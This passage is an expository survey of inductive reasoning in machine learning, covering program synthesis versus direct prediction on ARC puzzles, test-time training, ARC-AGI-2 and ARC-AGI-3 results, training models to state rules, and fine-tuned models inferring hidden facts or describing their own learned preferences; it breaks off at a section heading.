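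Researchers have compared inferring a program first with direct prediction mainly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has its own rule, which may involve counting, symmetry or objects that fall and collide. The solver typically sees two to five examples, each an input grid with its output grid, and must produce the output for a new input. Grids have up to 30 cells per side, and each cell has one of ten colours.

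### One puzzle solved in two ways

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, illustrate both designs with a puzzle whose inputs are 3 × 3 grids of black and grey cells. After three examples comes this query, shown with its answer (G is grey, B is blue, R is red and a dot is black):

```
Query      Answer

. . .      . . . . . .
. G .      . . . . . .
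G G G      . . B R . .
           . . R B . .
           B R B R B R
           R B R B R B
```

Each grey cell becomes a 2 × 2 checkerboard of blue and red, and each black cell becomes a 2 × 2 block of black.

The transductive model reads the examples and the query as text, with one word per cell, and outputs the 36 colours of the answer. It doesn't output a rule, so there is no program to run on the examples.

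The inductive model reads the same grids and writes a Python program. One program for this puzzle creates a black 6 × 6 grid, goes through the nine input cells and paints a checkerboard for each grey one. The computer runs the program on the three example inputs and discards it if any output is wrong. Otherwise, it runs the program on the query.

A comment at the top of this program describes a different rule, in which the whole grey pattern repeats across and down the larger grid. Following that rule would give the wrong answer, but the program still gives the right one because the computer ignores comments.

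### Early neural program synthesis

Program synthesis is the search for a program that reproduces given examples. *Beyond Either-Or Reasoning* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt, 2025) gives the example of a user who turns "John Smith" into "J. Smith" and "Ada Lovelace" into "A. Lovelace", and wants a program that does the same to other names. Traditional systems search through combinations of commands in a small purpose-built language. With 20 commands, there are 400 two-step programs and 3.2 million five-step programs. In neural program synthesis, a network learns to suggest likely programs.

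Devlin and colleagues worked on both designs in 2017. Their RobustFill system edited text like this, and according to Li and colleagues, they found that writing programs worked better than predicting the output directly. The transductive Karel network described earlier was also by Devlin and colleagues, who called it "neural program meta-induction."

Program search also came first on ARC, where a system that combined hand-written grid operations won the original Kaggle contest. By 2024 the leading team was using direct prediction, while Ryan Greenblatt had done well by sampling many Python programs from a general language model. These systems also differed in their models and training data, so their scores cannot show which approach was better.

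### Two models trained on the same puzzles

Li and colleagues kept everything else as similar as they could. For each of 100 ARC training puzzles, they wrote a Python program and a second function that generated suitable random input grids. A language model recombined and altered the descriptions of these puzzles to make new ones, then wrote programs for them. Running the programs produced example grids. The researchers removed puzzles whose programs behaved inconsistently or treated colours as numbers. This left at least 100,000 synthetic puzzles, each with a known rule.

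Both models started from the same language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and trained on the same puzzles. With D for the examples, x for the query, y for its output and f for the program, the losses were:

induction loss = −log p(f | D, x)

transduction loss = −log p(y | D, x)

In theory, this difference shouldn't matter much. If the inductive model proposes each program with the correct posterior probability, the share of its programs that produce a particular grid equals that grid's posterior predictive probability. A transductive model with the lowest possible log loss would give the grid the same probability. Li and colleagues similarly expect the two models to converge with unlimited training data.

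In practice, the models often solved different puzzles. On 400 test puzzles with two tries each, the transductive model solved 15.25% and the inductive model, which wrote 2,048 programs per puzzle, solved 18.78%. A combined system tried programs first and predicted the answer directly when no program fitted the examples. It solved 26.5%, so at most about 7.5% of the puzzles can have been solved by both models.

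Two networks can differ by chance, so Li and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Models of the same kind tended to solve the same puzzles, while models of different kinds did not.

A second benchmark, ConceptARC, groups puzzles by concept. Programs did better on counting, while direct prediction did better on judging whether a shape was more horizontal or more vertical. That distinction is easy to see but awkward to define in code. Each ConceptARC puzzle contains only one concept, so the benchmark doesn't test the ability to combine several concepts, the other advantage that Li and colleagues attribute to programs.

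Both models trained on the same puzzles, but the inductive model's training data included the program behind each puzzle, while the transductive model's contained only grids that the program had produced. The inductive model also depended more on the quality of the data. Using a stronger language model to invent the puzzles raised the inductive model's accuracy from 11.07% to 18.78% and the transductive model's from 13.5% to 15.25%.

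Which design scores higher also depends on how many programs the system can try. In a version that used less compute, made for ARC's private test set, the inductive model solved 4% of puzzles with a few hundred programs per puzzle, while the transductive model solved 18%.

Checking programs on the examples does not eliminate every wrong rule. About 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples gave the wrong answer to the query. One of them wrongly recoloured a shape according to its size, with yellow for up to ten cells, green for 11 to 20 and red for 21 to 30. About half of these errors came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would correct them.

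### Training on the test puzzle

Test-time training improves direct prediction by using the test puzzle's own examples as training data. The system hides the output of one example and trains the model to predict it from the other examples. Because a puzzle has only a few examples, the system also makes variants by swapping colours or rotating the grids. Training never uses the answer to the real query.

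Li and colleagues made about 12,000 practice problems from their 400 test puzzles in this way and mixed in 10,000 others. They also tried reranking, in which the model solves several transformed versions of a puzzle, and the system then reverses each transformation and picks the most common answer. The table shows results for larger versions of their models on the 400 puzzles.

| Solver | Puzzles solved in two tries |
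|---|---|
| Programs, 20,000 per puzzle with a majority vote | 38.0% |
| Direct prediction | 29.1% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training | 39.3% |
| Direct prediction with test-time training and reranking | 43.0% |
| Programs first, then direct prediction with both additions | 56.8% |
| Average person | 60.2% |
| Best person | 97.8% |

With test-time training, direct prediction scored slightly higher than inferring programs, but combining the two still helped. Akyürek and colleagues later reached 61.9% by improving the test-time training and using both of Li and colleagues' models, compared with 47.1% without those models. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that test-time training does not fully replace program synthesis, although the comparison also removes their direct-prediction model.

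Test-time training also makes the two designs harder to tell apart because, as in MAML, the examples change the network's weights before it answers. In Li and colleagues' version, the model trains on all the test puzzles together and still receives the examples as input when it answers, so its weights don't have to contain the rule for any particular puzzle.

Other systems come closer to storing a rule. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the examples of every puzzle and learned a separate vector for each one. Each training sequence held just one input grid and its output, so the network has to answer a query from its weights and the puzzle's vector. That vector works much like the task vectors in the Markov chain experiments. CompressARC goes further by training a new network on each puzzle with no other data, and as with MAML, the trained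 weights act like a rule that nobody can read. The method looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, put its accuracy at about 20–34% on the original puzzles.

### Combining both within one solver

Running the two designs side by side solves a problem only if one of them can solve all of it. Zenkner and colleagues argue that this wastes their strengths, because a problem usually has several steps and each design may fail on a different one. In their experiments with lists of numbers, the program writer found the command for a running product, while the direct predictor gave malformed output. On another step, the program writer divided by four instead of three, but the direct predictor got the numbers right. Neither model alone could solve a problem that contained both steps.

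An earlier system, ExeDec, has the direct predictor propose the result of each step and the program writer find a command that produces it. A wrong proposal can then lead every later step astray. Zenkner and colleagues' system, TIIPS, uses proposals only when it needs them:

1. The program writer tries to solve the whole problem alone.
2. If it fails, it starts again, and the predictor proposes the result of the first step.
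3. The program writer chooses a command with that result as its target. The computer runs the command, and the search continues from what the command actually produced.
4. If this attempt fails too, the next one uses proposals for the first two steps, and so on.

The system stops when it has a program that reproduces all the examples, so the answer is still a program that a person can read and reuse. Across three kinds of problem, TIIPS outperformed earlier systems, and its programs were closer to the ones that had generated the examples. But the proposals always cover the opening steps, so if the program writer fails only at step three, it still has to accept proposals for steps one and two. This falls short of the paper's stated aim of letting whichever method suits a step lead.

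Combining solvers also helped when one of them had no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a purely symbolic solver that searches for short programs. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the benchmark, released in March 2025. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition with about 24%, it scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

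Many recent systems use a refinement loop, in which the solver proposes an answer or a program, gets feedback and revises it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes a loop built by the company Poetiq, in which a language model writes code, runs it, checks the result and fixes the errors. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it solved 75% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for less than $8 each. Li and colleagues' system had sampled thousands of programs independently and did not use the failures to improve later ones. A loop can instead take a program that gets, say, two of three examples right and revise it based on the one it fails.

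*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, also counts methods that revise a network's weights as refinement. By this definition, test-time training and program repair are versions of the same process, although they differ in what a person can check afterwards.

### Does exact execution explain what carries over?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) offer a general reason to prefer programs in *Exactness at Inference*. They claim that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if it executes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. A close approximation is not enough, because nothing guarantees that it stays close outside that distribution.

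Their simplest case is the function x². A common type of neural network can only join straight lines together, so it approximates the curve within its training range by a chain of short segments. Beyond that range, it continues along the last segment. If the training data stop at x = 4, where the curve has a slope of 8, a line with that slope reaches 784 at x = 100, while the correct value is 10,000. More data from the same range improves the fit there, but the network still continues in a straight line beyond it.

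Errors can also build up over several steps. If each step doubles any error in its input, an error of 0.0001 grows to more than 100 after 20 steps. Exact steps introduce no error that later steps could double. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that programs are better at combining concepts.

The criterion applies to how a system computes its answer, not to how it found the rule. A neural network may guide the search for a program, provided that the program alone computes the output. Rocha and colleagues express this as a rule that a result is subject to the limits of every fitted component involved in computing it. The inductive model of Li and colleagues meets the criterion because the language model chooses the program but does not compute the grid.

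In one experiment, Rocha and colleagues drew training points from the function sin(x² + y²) at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin. A search over formulas recovered the function exactly. The researchers then tested distances from 2.2 to 4. Because the sine repeats, the training data already determined the answer to 56.3% of these queries, and on those the formula's error was practically zero. A group of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43, although the function stays between −1 and 1.

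The search succeeded because sine was on its list of available operations. When the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula. One can therefore object that whoever designs the programming language supplies much of the answer. Rocha and colleagues reply that a neural network depends just as heavily on its designers' choices, through its architecture and training method, and that a list of operations at least lets others inspect those choices. This is a good reply to the claim that only programs need built-in assumptions, but exact execution is still useful only if someone has chosen a language that can express the rule.

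Exact execution also doesn't help when the program is wrong. The program that coloured shapes by size ran exactly as written and gave the wrong grid. Rocha and colleagues accept this but argue that such an error is easier to find, because it is in a rule that someone can read.

Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion predicts why programs and direct prediction solve different ARC puzzles, but Li and colleagues had published that result two years earlier. Direct prediction also solves many puzzles whose rules are new to the model. Rocha and colleagues reply, correctly, that a high score does not establish exactness. But an ARC grid has a finite number of cells and ten colours, and a network only needs to rank the right colour first in each cell, which an approximation can be good enough to do. The criterion explains what would guarantee right answers on arbitrarily large or distant cases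 more convincingly than it explains what it takes to solve a new puzzle.

The remaining difficulty is the size of the search. Ten commands can form a billion different nine-step programs. If the problem splits into three stages of three steps, and the solver can check each stage separately, there are only 3,000 candidates. Rocha and colleagues recommend such splitting, but the solver must first identify where each stage begins and ends.

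### ARC-AGI-2 at the end of 2026

The winner of the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24.03% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% and that three other teams also passed the 85% target. Competition entries must run offline on limited hardware. Among commercial models, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three score 98.5% on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1.

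*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a 2026 entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It runs several copies of an open-weight language model as agents. Each agent writes transformation programs and tests them in its own workspace, without seeing the others' work. A refiner, which uses the same model, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate grids.

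If the refiner changes a grid in this last step, a neural network has helped to compute the answer, so under Rocha and colleagues' rule about paths, the guarantee that comes from running a program no longer applies. The refiner may also correct programs that fit the examples for the wrong reason. Frieder attributes the system's performance to many complementary design and training choices, so its score does not show how much the programs contributed.

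### Games with no stated rules

In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the agent has to gather its own examples. Each task is a game on a 64 × 64 grid with several levels. The agent sees which actions it may take, but has to work out what they do and what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed on their first attempt.

Frieder's agents handle these games by keeping records. An agent forms a hypothesis about a rule, such as what a certain action does, and tests it with a short series of moves. It writes the result to a file that lists confirmed rules separately from rejected hypotheses, and saves any scripts it might need again. When the model's input fills up and the model has to start afresh, the files remain, so the agent doesn't have to repeat experiments. The model's weights don't change during a game. This system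 scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

What an agent can remember has a large effect on its score. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the alternative set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, in compressed form when that becomes too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal give these results:

| Model | Own notes only | Reasoning kept |
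|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard set-up, at 81.2%. The gaps suggest that the lower scores partly measure how well a model takes notes, since a model may work out a rule, fail to write it down and have to discover it again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its reasoning.

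ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra described the games in compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is some evidence that the model inferred rules, even though nobody required it to write a program.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) do require programs. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, models wrote each game's mechanics as a program, tested it against everything that had happened so far and planned moves by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%. The gain may not come only from the programs, because the method also changed how the model stored and used its observations, and OpenAI's experiment showed that memory alone can make a large difference.

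*Tycho* (2026) isolates the effect of programs better. It compares agents that reason directly with agents that write a program themselves, ask another agent to build one, or have their program repaired automatically after a failed prediction. With the newest models, every version averages at least 98.68% on the 25 public games. GPT-6.2 models still need fewer moves when they use programs. Claude models write a program only when prompted, and they need fewer moves with automatic repairs. These scores are too close to 100% to show whether programs also help agents solve harder games.

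### What a right answer leaves open

An agent can finish a level without learning the game's rule. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) cites ARC Prize's analysis of 160 records of play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents noticed what an action did in one place but did not work out the general rule. Others assumed the game worked like one they already knew, or passed an early level with a method that failed on later ones. Newer models score far higher, so they probably make these mistakes less often, but completing a level still doesn't rule them out.

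It is also unclear how new the test puzzles' rules were to the models. Li and colleagues trained their models on up to 400,000 synthetic puzzles before testing them. The researchers argue that the real training data were the 160 programs they eventually wrote by hand, and that the rest were only variations on them. Many test puzzles probably combined concepts that the models had already practised in the outer loop, even though the rules themselves were new in the inner loop. *ARC Prize 2025* likewise links the performance of reasoning models to how much they already know about a domain.

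Even a program that solves a puzzle may not contain the puzzle's rule. Li and colleagues give two programs for the checkerboard puzzle. One reads the size of the input grid and makes the output twice as large. The other always loops over three rows and three columns. Both produce the right grid for every example and for the query, because all the inputs are 3 × 3. The program with the fixed loop would ignore the last row and column of a 4 × 4 grid. Both programs get the same ARC score, and only testing them on more grids with the same rule could distinguish them.

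## Can a language model be trained to state the rule in words before answering?

Some rules, such as "rephrase the sentence in formal language", are easy to state in English but hard to write as a program. A computer cannot run a rule stated in English exactly, so another language model usually has to read and apply it, and that model can make mistakes even if the rule is right.

### Asking for a rule and checking it

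Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, tested whether models could write such rules. Their prompt listed five inputs with the outputs a friend had supposedly written after reading an instruction, and the model had to complete the sentence "The instruction was". The researchers then gave the resulting instruction to a model without the examples and scored its answers on new cases. Across 24 tasks, instructions written by people scored 66.4. Those from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 43.6, and those from the original GPT-3 scored 6.5.

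A plausible instruction can describe a pattern in the examples rather than the rule behind the task. For a task about plurals, InstructGPT wrote "Add 's' to the end of each word", which works for "cat" but not for "child".

*Hypothesis Search* (2023) added a way to check the rules. A language model proposed rules in words and turned them into programs, which a computer could test on the examples. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also had the model revise its rules. GPT-4 proposed up to five rules, and a conventional program applied each one to the examples. GPT-4 then received the best rule to revise, along with the examples that rule had got wrong, for up to three rounds.

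One of their tests used small invented languages with 14 examples each, like those of Lake and Baroni. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 61.7% of the queries right but never got every query in a language right. With three rounds of proposing and checking a single rule, it got every query right in 95% of the languages. But this improvement depended on the conventional program that applied the rules. When GPT-4 had to apply its own rules, the share of languages it solved completely fell from more than 80% to almost zero.

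More recently, in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried hypothesis refinement and three related prompting methods on text adventure games with hidden rules. The methods helped somewhat when the rule determined which item the player needed, but did not reliably help when it determined which steps to take.

### Training the model that writes the rule

In *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write more useful rules. Their method, CoDI, uses two copies of a language model. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

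1. The inducer reads three support examples but not the query. It writes a rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a scope that says when the rule applies and when it doesn't.
2. The solver reads this text and the query, and answers. Its weights stay fixed throughout.
3. The training program rewards the inducer according to how well the solver did.

The query is hidden from the inducer because the inducer could otherwise write the answer into the rule. For each set of examples, the inducer writes eight versions, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. This stage needs no correct rules to copy, but before it begins, the inducer practises the three-part format on texts written by Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model from Google.

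The reward compares the solver's accuracy with the new rule, a, to a running average of its earlier accuracy on the same task, b:

g = (a − b) / max(b^α (1 − b)^(1−α), 0.05)

reward = ln(1 + 10|g|) × (1 + 0.5c), with a minus sign if accuracy fell

Here α is 0.7 for gains and 0.3 for losses, and c is the solver's confidence, an average of the probabilities it gave to the successive parts of its answer. Without the confidence term, raising accuracy from 10% to 20% gives a reward of 1.82, while raising it from 90% to 100% gives 1.15. The inducer therefore can't get most of its reward from easy tasks. High confidence increases the reward when accuracy improves and the penalty when accuracy falls.

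Wang and colleagues tested the models on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of problems for language models. Some test questions were new examples of tasks used in training, and others came from tasks kept out of training.

| How Qwen3-4B answered | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, from the examples | 29.3% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, stating a rule first | 30.0% | 38.3% |
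| After meta-training without stated rules | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| After CoDI, from the examples | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| After CoDI, stating a rule first | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Asking a model to state a rule before answering, without training it to do so, made it worse on held-out tasks. This happened even with much stronger models, as Gemini 3 Flash fell from 84.0% to 78.7% and GPT-5 from 73.7% to 61.7%. After CoDI training, stating the rule helped by about 35 percentage points on training tasks but only 10 on held-out ones, so much of what the inducer learned may be specific to the tasks it was trained on. CoDI also improved two other small models on held-out tasks, Gemma-3-4B by 11 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 4.

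The third row uses the method from *MetaICL* (2021), which trains a model on many tasks to predict an answer directly from a set of examples. Wang and colleagues trained this baseline with the same amount of computation as CoDI and concluded that training across tasks is not enough without explicit rules. But the baseline's score on a mathematics benchmark also fell from 63.1% to 16.8%, so the training seems to have damaged the model's general abilities. A meta-trained model that had kept those abilities would be a fairer comparison.

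### Where CoDI's gain comes from

One of the paper's example tasks, Navigate, asks whether a series of moves leads back to the starting point. The three support examples are "north 2, south 2", "east 3, west 3" and "north 1, south 1, east 2, west 2", all with the answer "yes". Given "north 4, south 2, east 3, west 1", the untrained model matched the query to the third example and answered "yes". The trained inducer wrote a rule for updating coordinates, and the solver followed it to the point (2, 2) and correctly answered "no".

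The examples alone don't require this rule, because "always answer yes" fits them too. But each BIG-Bench question comes with an instruction to check for a return to the start, so the inducer only has to work out how to check. Working that out is useful, but easier than discovering a hidden rule like those in the tile games.

Part of the benefit could also come from the format. Without the procedure section, accuracy on held-out tasks fell to 2.7%, compared with 39.7% without the rule section and 33.7% without the scope section. The procedure specifies how to write the answer, for example as "Yes" or "No", and the scoring accepts only exact matches. Accuracy of 2.7% is so low that many answers were probably in the wrong form, so it doesn't show that the procedure contains nearly all the useful reasoning.

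Format can't explain the whole gain, though. An inducer trained only on the format scored 40.0% on held-out tasks, barely above the untrained model's 38.3%. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *StrategyBench*, the benchmark that supplied CoDI's training tasks. Fine-tuning a model on good examples of stated strategies raised the share of strategies it formatted correctly from 6.7% to 62.1% on familiar tasks, but the solver's accuracy fell slightly. The rewards based on the solver's answers seem to be what makes CoDI's rules more useful.

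With the same 4-billion-parameter solver, the trained inducer's rules led to 62% accuracy, compared with 57% for rules from an untrained model eight times its size. Solvers with 8 and 32 billion parameters used the trained inducer's rules about as well as the original solver did, but one with 14 billion scored only 51.1%. Other solvers can therefore use the rules, though how much the rules help depends on the solver.

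Wang and colleagues also report that CoDI helps when the model no longer writes a rule at test time, but the table shows a gain of only 2.2 points on held-out tasks, less than a quarter of the full improvement. The gain was much larger when they let the model reason before answering. On a subset of held-out questions, accuracy rose from 45.2% before training to 92.4% after. The model may have learned to work out a rule as part of its reasoning. But these scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the subset includes only questions for which the model produced a valid record of its reasoning both before and after training.

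The researchers ran a leave-one-out test to see whether the inducer was just copying one example. They generated a rule from three examples, then removed one example and generated the rule again. They turned both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the difference between them, where 0 means no difference. The average difference across ten kinds of task fell from 0.325 before training to 0.087 after it.

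This suggests that the trained inducer depends less on any single example. It would also do well on this test if it recognised a familiar task and recalled a standard procedure, and seven of the ten tasks were training tasks. However, the difference fell on the two held-out tasks too. On one of them, which was about the grammar of nonsense words, it fell from about 0.25 to 0.04. Training in a fixed format may also make any two rules look more alike. Measuring how much the rule varies when the inducer sees the same three examples twice would help separate these explanations.

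Two other details make the 63.0% less certain. The paper lists four kinds of task, including Boolean expressions and elementary mathematics, as training tasks in one place and as unfamiliar tasks in another. The method is also very sensitive to its settings. Changing the weight on confidence from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7 cut accuracy on held-out tasks to 44.7% or 47.0%, below the untrained model's accuracy from the examples alone.

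Stated rules can help even without training if the solver also reasons step by step. Tan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write strategies for Qwen3-4B. On numerical tasks, accuracy was 57.3% with step-by-step reasoning alone, 15.9% with a strategy alone and 69.6% with both. The combination worked best in all six task categories. However, the larger model wrote the strategies, so some of the gain may come from its abilities.

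### Training on computed uncertainty

CoDI's inducer writes one rule, even when several fit the examples. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to give the probabilities of different answers without stating a rule.

They started by having a language model invent a scenario, such as a sports tournament with a few known results, and questions about it, such as how strong one of the players is. The model then wrote a probabilistic program, which describes how hidden quantities like strength and effort produce the results. Running inference on this program gave a probability for each possible answer from 0 to 100. The researchers made almost 15,000 scenarios in this way and used the probabilities as training targets for two small language models. If the program gives answer k a probability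 of p(k) and the network gives it q(k), the loss is:

loss = −Σ p(k) log q(k), summed over all answers k

In the log-loss argument of Ortega and colleagues, the correct probabilities appear only as an average over many tasks. Here the program calculates them in advance, so each training case contains the whole distribution. Zhang's team could also train on single samples, which are noisier but much easier to produce.

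The trained models came closer to the programs' answers on scenarios whose structure was absent from training, such as a new pattern of wins and losses. They also matched human judgements better. Before training, the models tended to put too much probability on multiples of ten. The researchers also edited a scenario step by step to make one player look stronger. The untrained model's estimate levelled off towards the end, while the trained model's kept rising, as the program's did.

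The trained models were also more accurate than Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against programs from the same process that had produced the training data, so a model that made different but reasonable assumptions about how strength affects results would lose points. Better performance on outside benchmarks, including one that tests numerical estimates, is stronger evidence that the training taught something general.

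### Does longer reasoning help to find hidden rules?

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, were worse at finding rules than non-reasoning models. They wrote records of play for chess, poker, dice and blackjack that followed a mixture of ordinary and invented rules. One chess piece, for example, moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Eight models read the records and had to state the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule matched the real one.

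Most models found more than 90% of the ordinary rules. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%. The researchers classified the mistakes of three reasoning models. The most common mistake was doing arithmetic on things that aren't numbers, such as card suits, which accounted for 40–61% of the errors, depending on the model and the game.

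Jin and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each reasoning step moves the guess towards the answer but also adds noise. They argue that the expected error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer. But noise alone doesn't make the error rise again. Suppose the squared error starts at 4, and each step halves the distance to the answer while the noise adds 0.25 to the squared error. The squared error then falls from 4 to 1.25, 0.56 and 0.39, and settles at about 0.33. For it to rise again, something else has to get worse during the reasoning, such as the choice of what to work on next.

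Constraining the reasoning helped. The models received a template for breaking the problem into parts, worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With such guidance, accuracy on three invented rules rose by 20–40% in chess and dice. The reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones in most games, so the problem was the lack of guidance rather than reasoning itself. The reasoning models' small size may also have contributed, because two of the four had only 32 billion parameters and a third was a "mini" version.

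Newer models have produced different results. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 models on a game in which the player sees three things that fit a hidden category and proposes further sets of three to test. The first three might all be vertebrates when the category is "animals". A player who guesses "vertebrates" and tests only more vertebrates will always hear that they fit. To discover that the guess is too narrow, the player has to test a set that includes an invertebrate, such as a beetle.

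GPT-5.2-Chat, a reasoning model, found the category in 75% of games, compared with 41% for the best model without extended reasoning. The stronger reasoning models more often tested things that their current guess ruled out, and models that did this tended to succeed. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, scored only 12% and 21%, worse than every model without extended reasoning. These games also tested a different skill from the 2025 games, where the models could not choose their own tests.

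*MMR-Life* (2026) compares short and long reasoning within the same models, using questions about sets of photographs. On questions that required inferring a rule, step-by-step prompts lowered the scores of ordinary models, and a larger reasoning budget didn't help reasoning models. Longer reasoning did help with analogies. The claim that reasoning models are worse at finding rules no longer holds in general, but more reasoning doesn't reliably help either.

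GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the newest models can reason at length and still do well on tasks with hidden rules, but the experiment did not test how well the model would do if it answered immediately.

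## Does a model trained only on answers pick up the rule behind them?

In most of the experiments so far, the model read a task's examples in its input. A language model can also learn from them one at a time during fine-tuning, which changes its weights, and then answer questions without having them in its input. If it can then state a rule that no training document states, training must have combined evidence from many documents.

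### A city identified by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) called this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. In one of their five tasks, they gave Paris the codename "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about its distance and direction from other cities. One statement put it 16,900 km from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and a third distance determines which is correct.

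The researchers hid five cities in this way and used about 5,000 training examples for each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model could not copy the location of a close neighbour. When asked which city each codename stood for, ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. When asked to pick a common food from the hidden city over foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one a probability of 57%.

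A model might say "Paris" often, whatever the question, so the researchers also measured how likely it was to say "Paris" when asked about the other codenames. The models consistently beat this baseline. In another comparison, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training documents in its input instead of fine-tuning it on them. It had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, and it essentially failed. The fine-tuned models therefore probably identified the city during training, rather than recalling stored distances and working it out when asked.

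In another task, each document gave one input and output of a function with a meaningless name. There were 19 functions, and each input from −99 to 98 appeared about 13 times per function, so a model could have answered the training questions by memorizing a table. But the models could also write Python definitions of most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, and find the input that produces a given output. They even managed x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in ordinary training text.

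The models struggled with functions that both multiply and add. When they had to apply one function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, although they had been trained on such combinations of other functions. In a harder version, the functions had no names, and the model had to say which two out of five had produced the training data. It did poorly, though better than the baseline. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

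### Models that describe their trained behaviour

The hidden rule can also be a way of making decisions. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report a more detailed rule. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. He always took the one with the higher score:

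score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here the a's are the condo's attributes on a common scale, and the w's are Macbeth's weights, drawn at random between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each character and never showed it the weights.

GPT-4o learned the preferences well, and the weights implied by its new choices had a correlation of 0.84 with the true ones. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it was weighing each attribute. Its reports had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights implied by its choices, compared with only 0.10 before fine-tuning, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. But the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in those weights, so the model followed the rule much better than it could describe it.

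Plunkett and colleagues then trained the model to report the weights of half the characters. This raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and also helped the model report preferences it had before any fine-tuning. They do not claim that the model finds its weights by introspection. Training on the choices may have separately changed what the model chooses and what it says about its choices.

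In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the order by teaching the model the rules before showing it any cases. Abduction means inferring the best explanation for an observation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots, with no sample replies. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then put sample replies into a conversation as if GPT-4o had written them, and asked it for its name.

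GPT-4o could infer the name only for Pangolin. It was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of vowels than after seeing none. The success with Pangolin may have depended on an obvious cue, since German text is easy to connect with a description that mentions German. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The model adopted this pattern more strongly if it had already learned the description of Axolotl.

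### Adding a single direction

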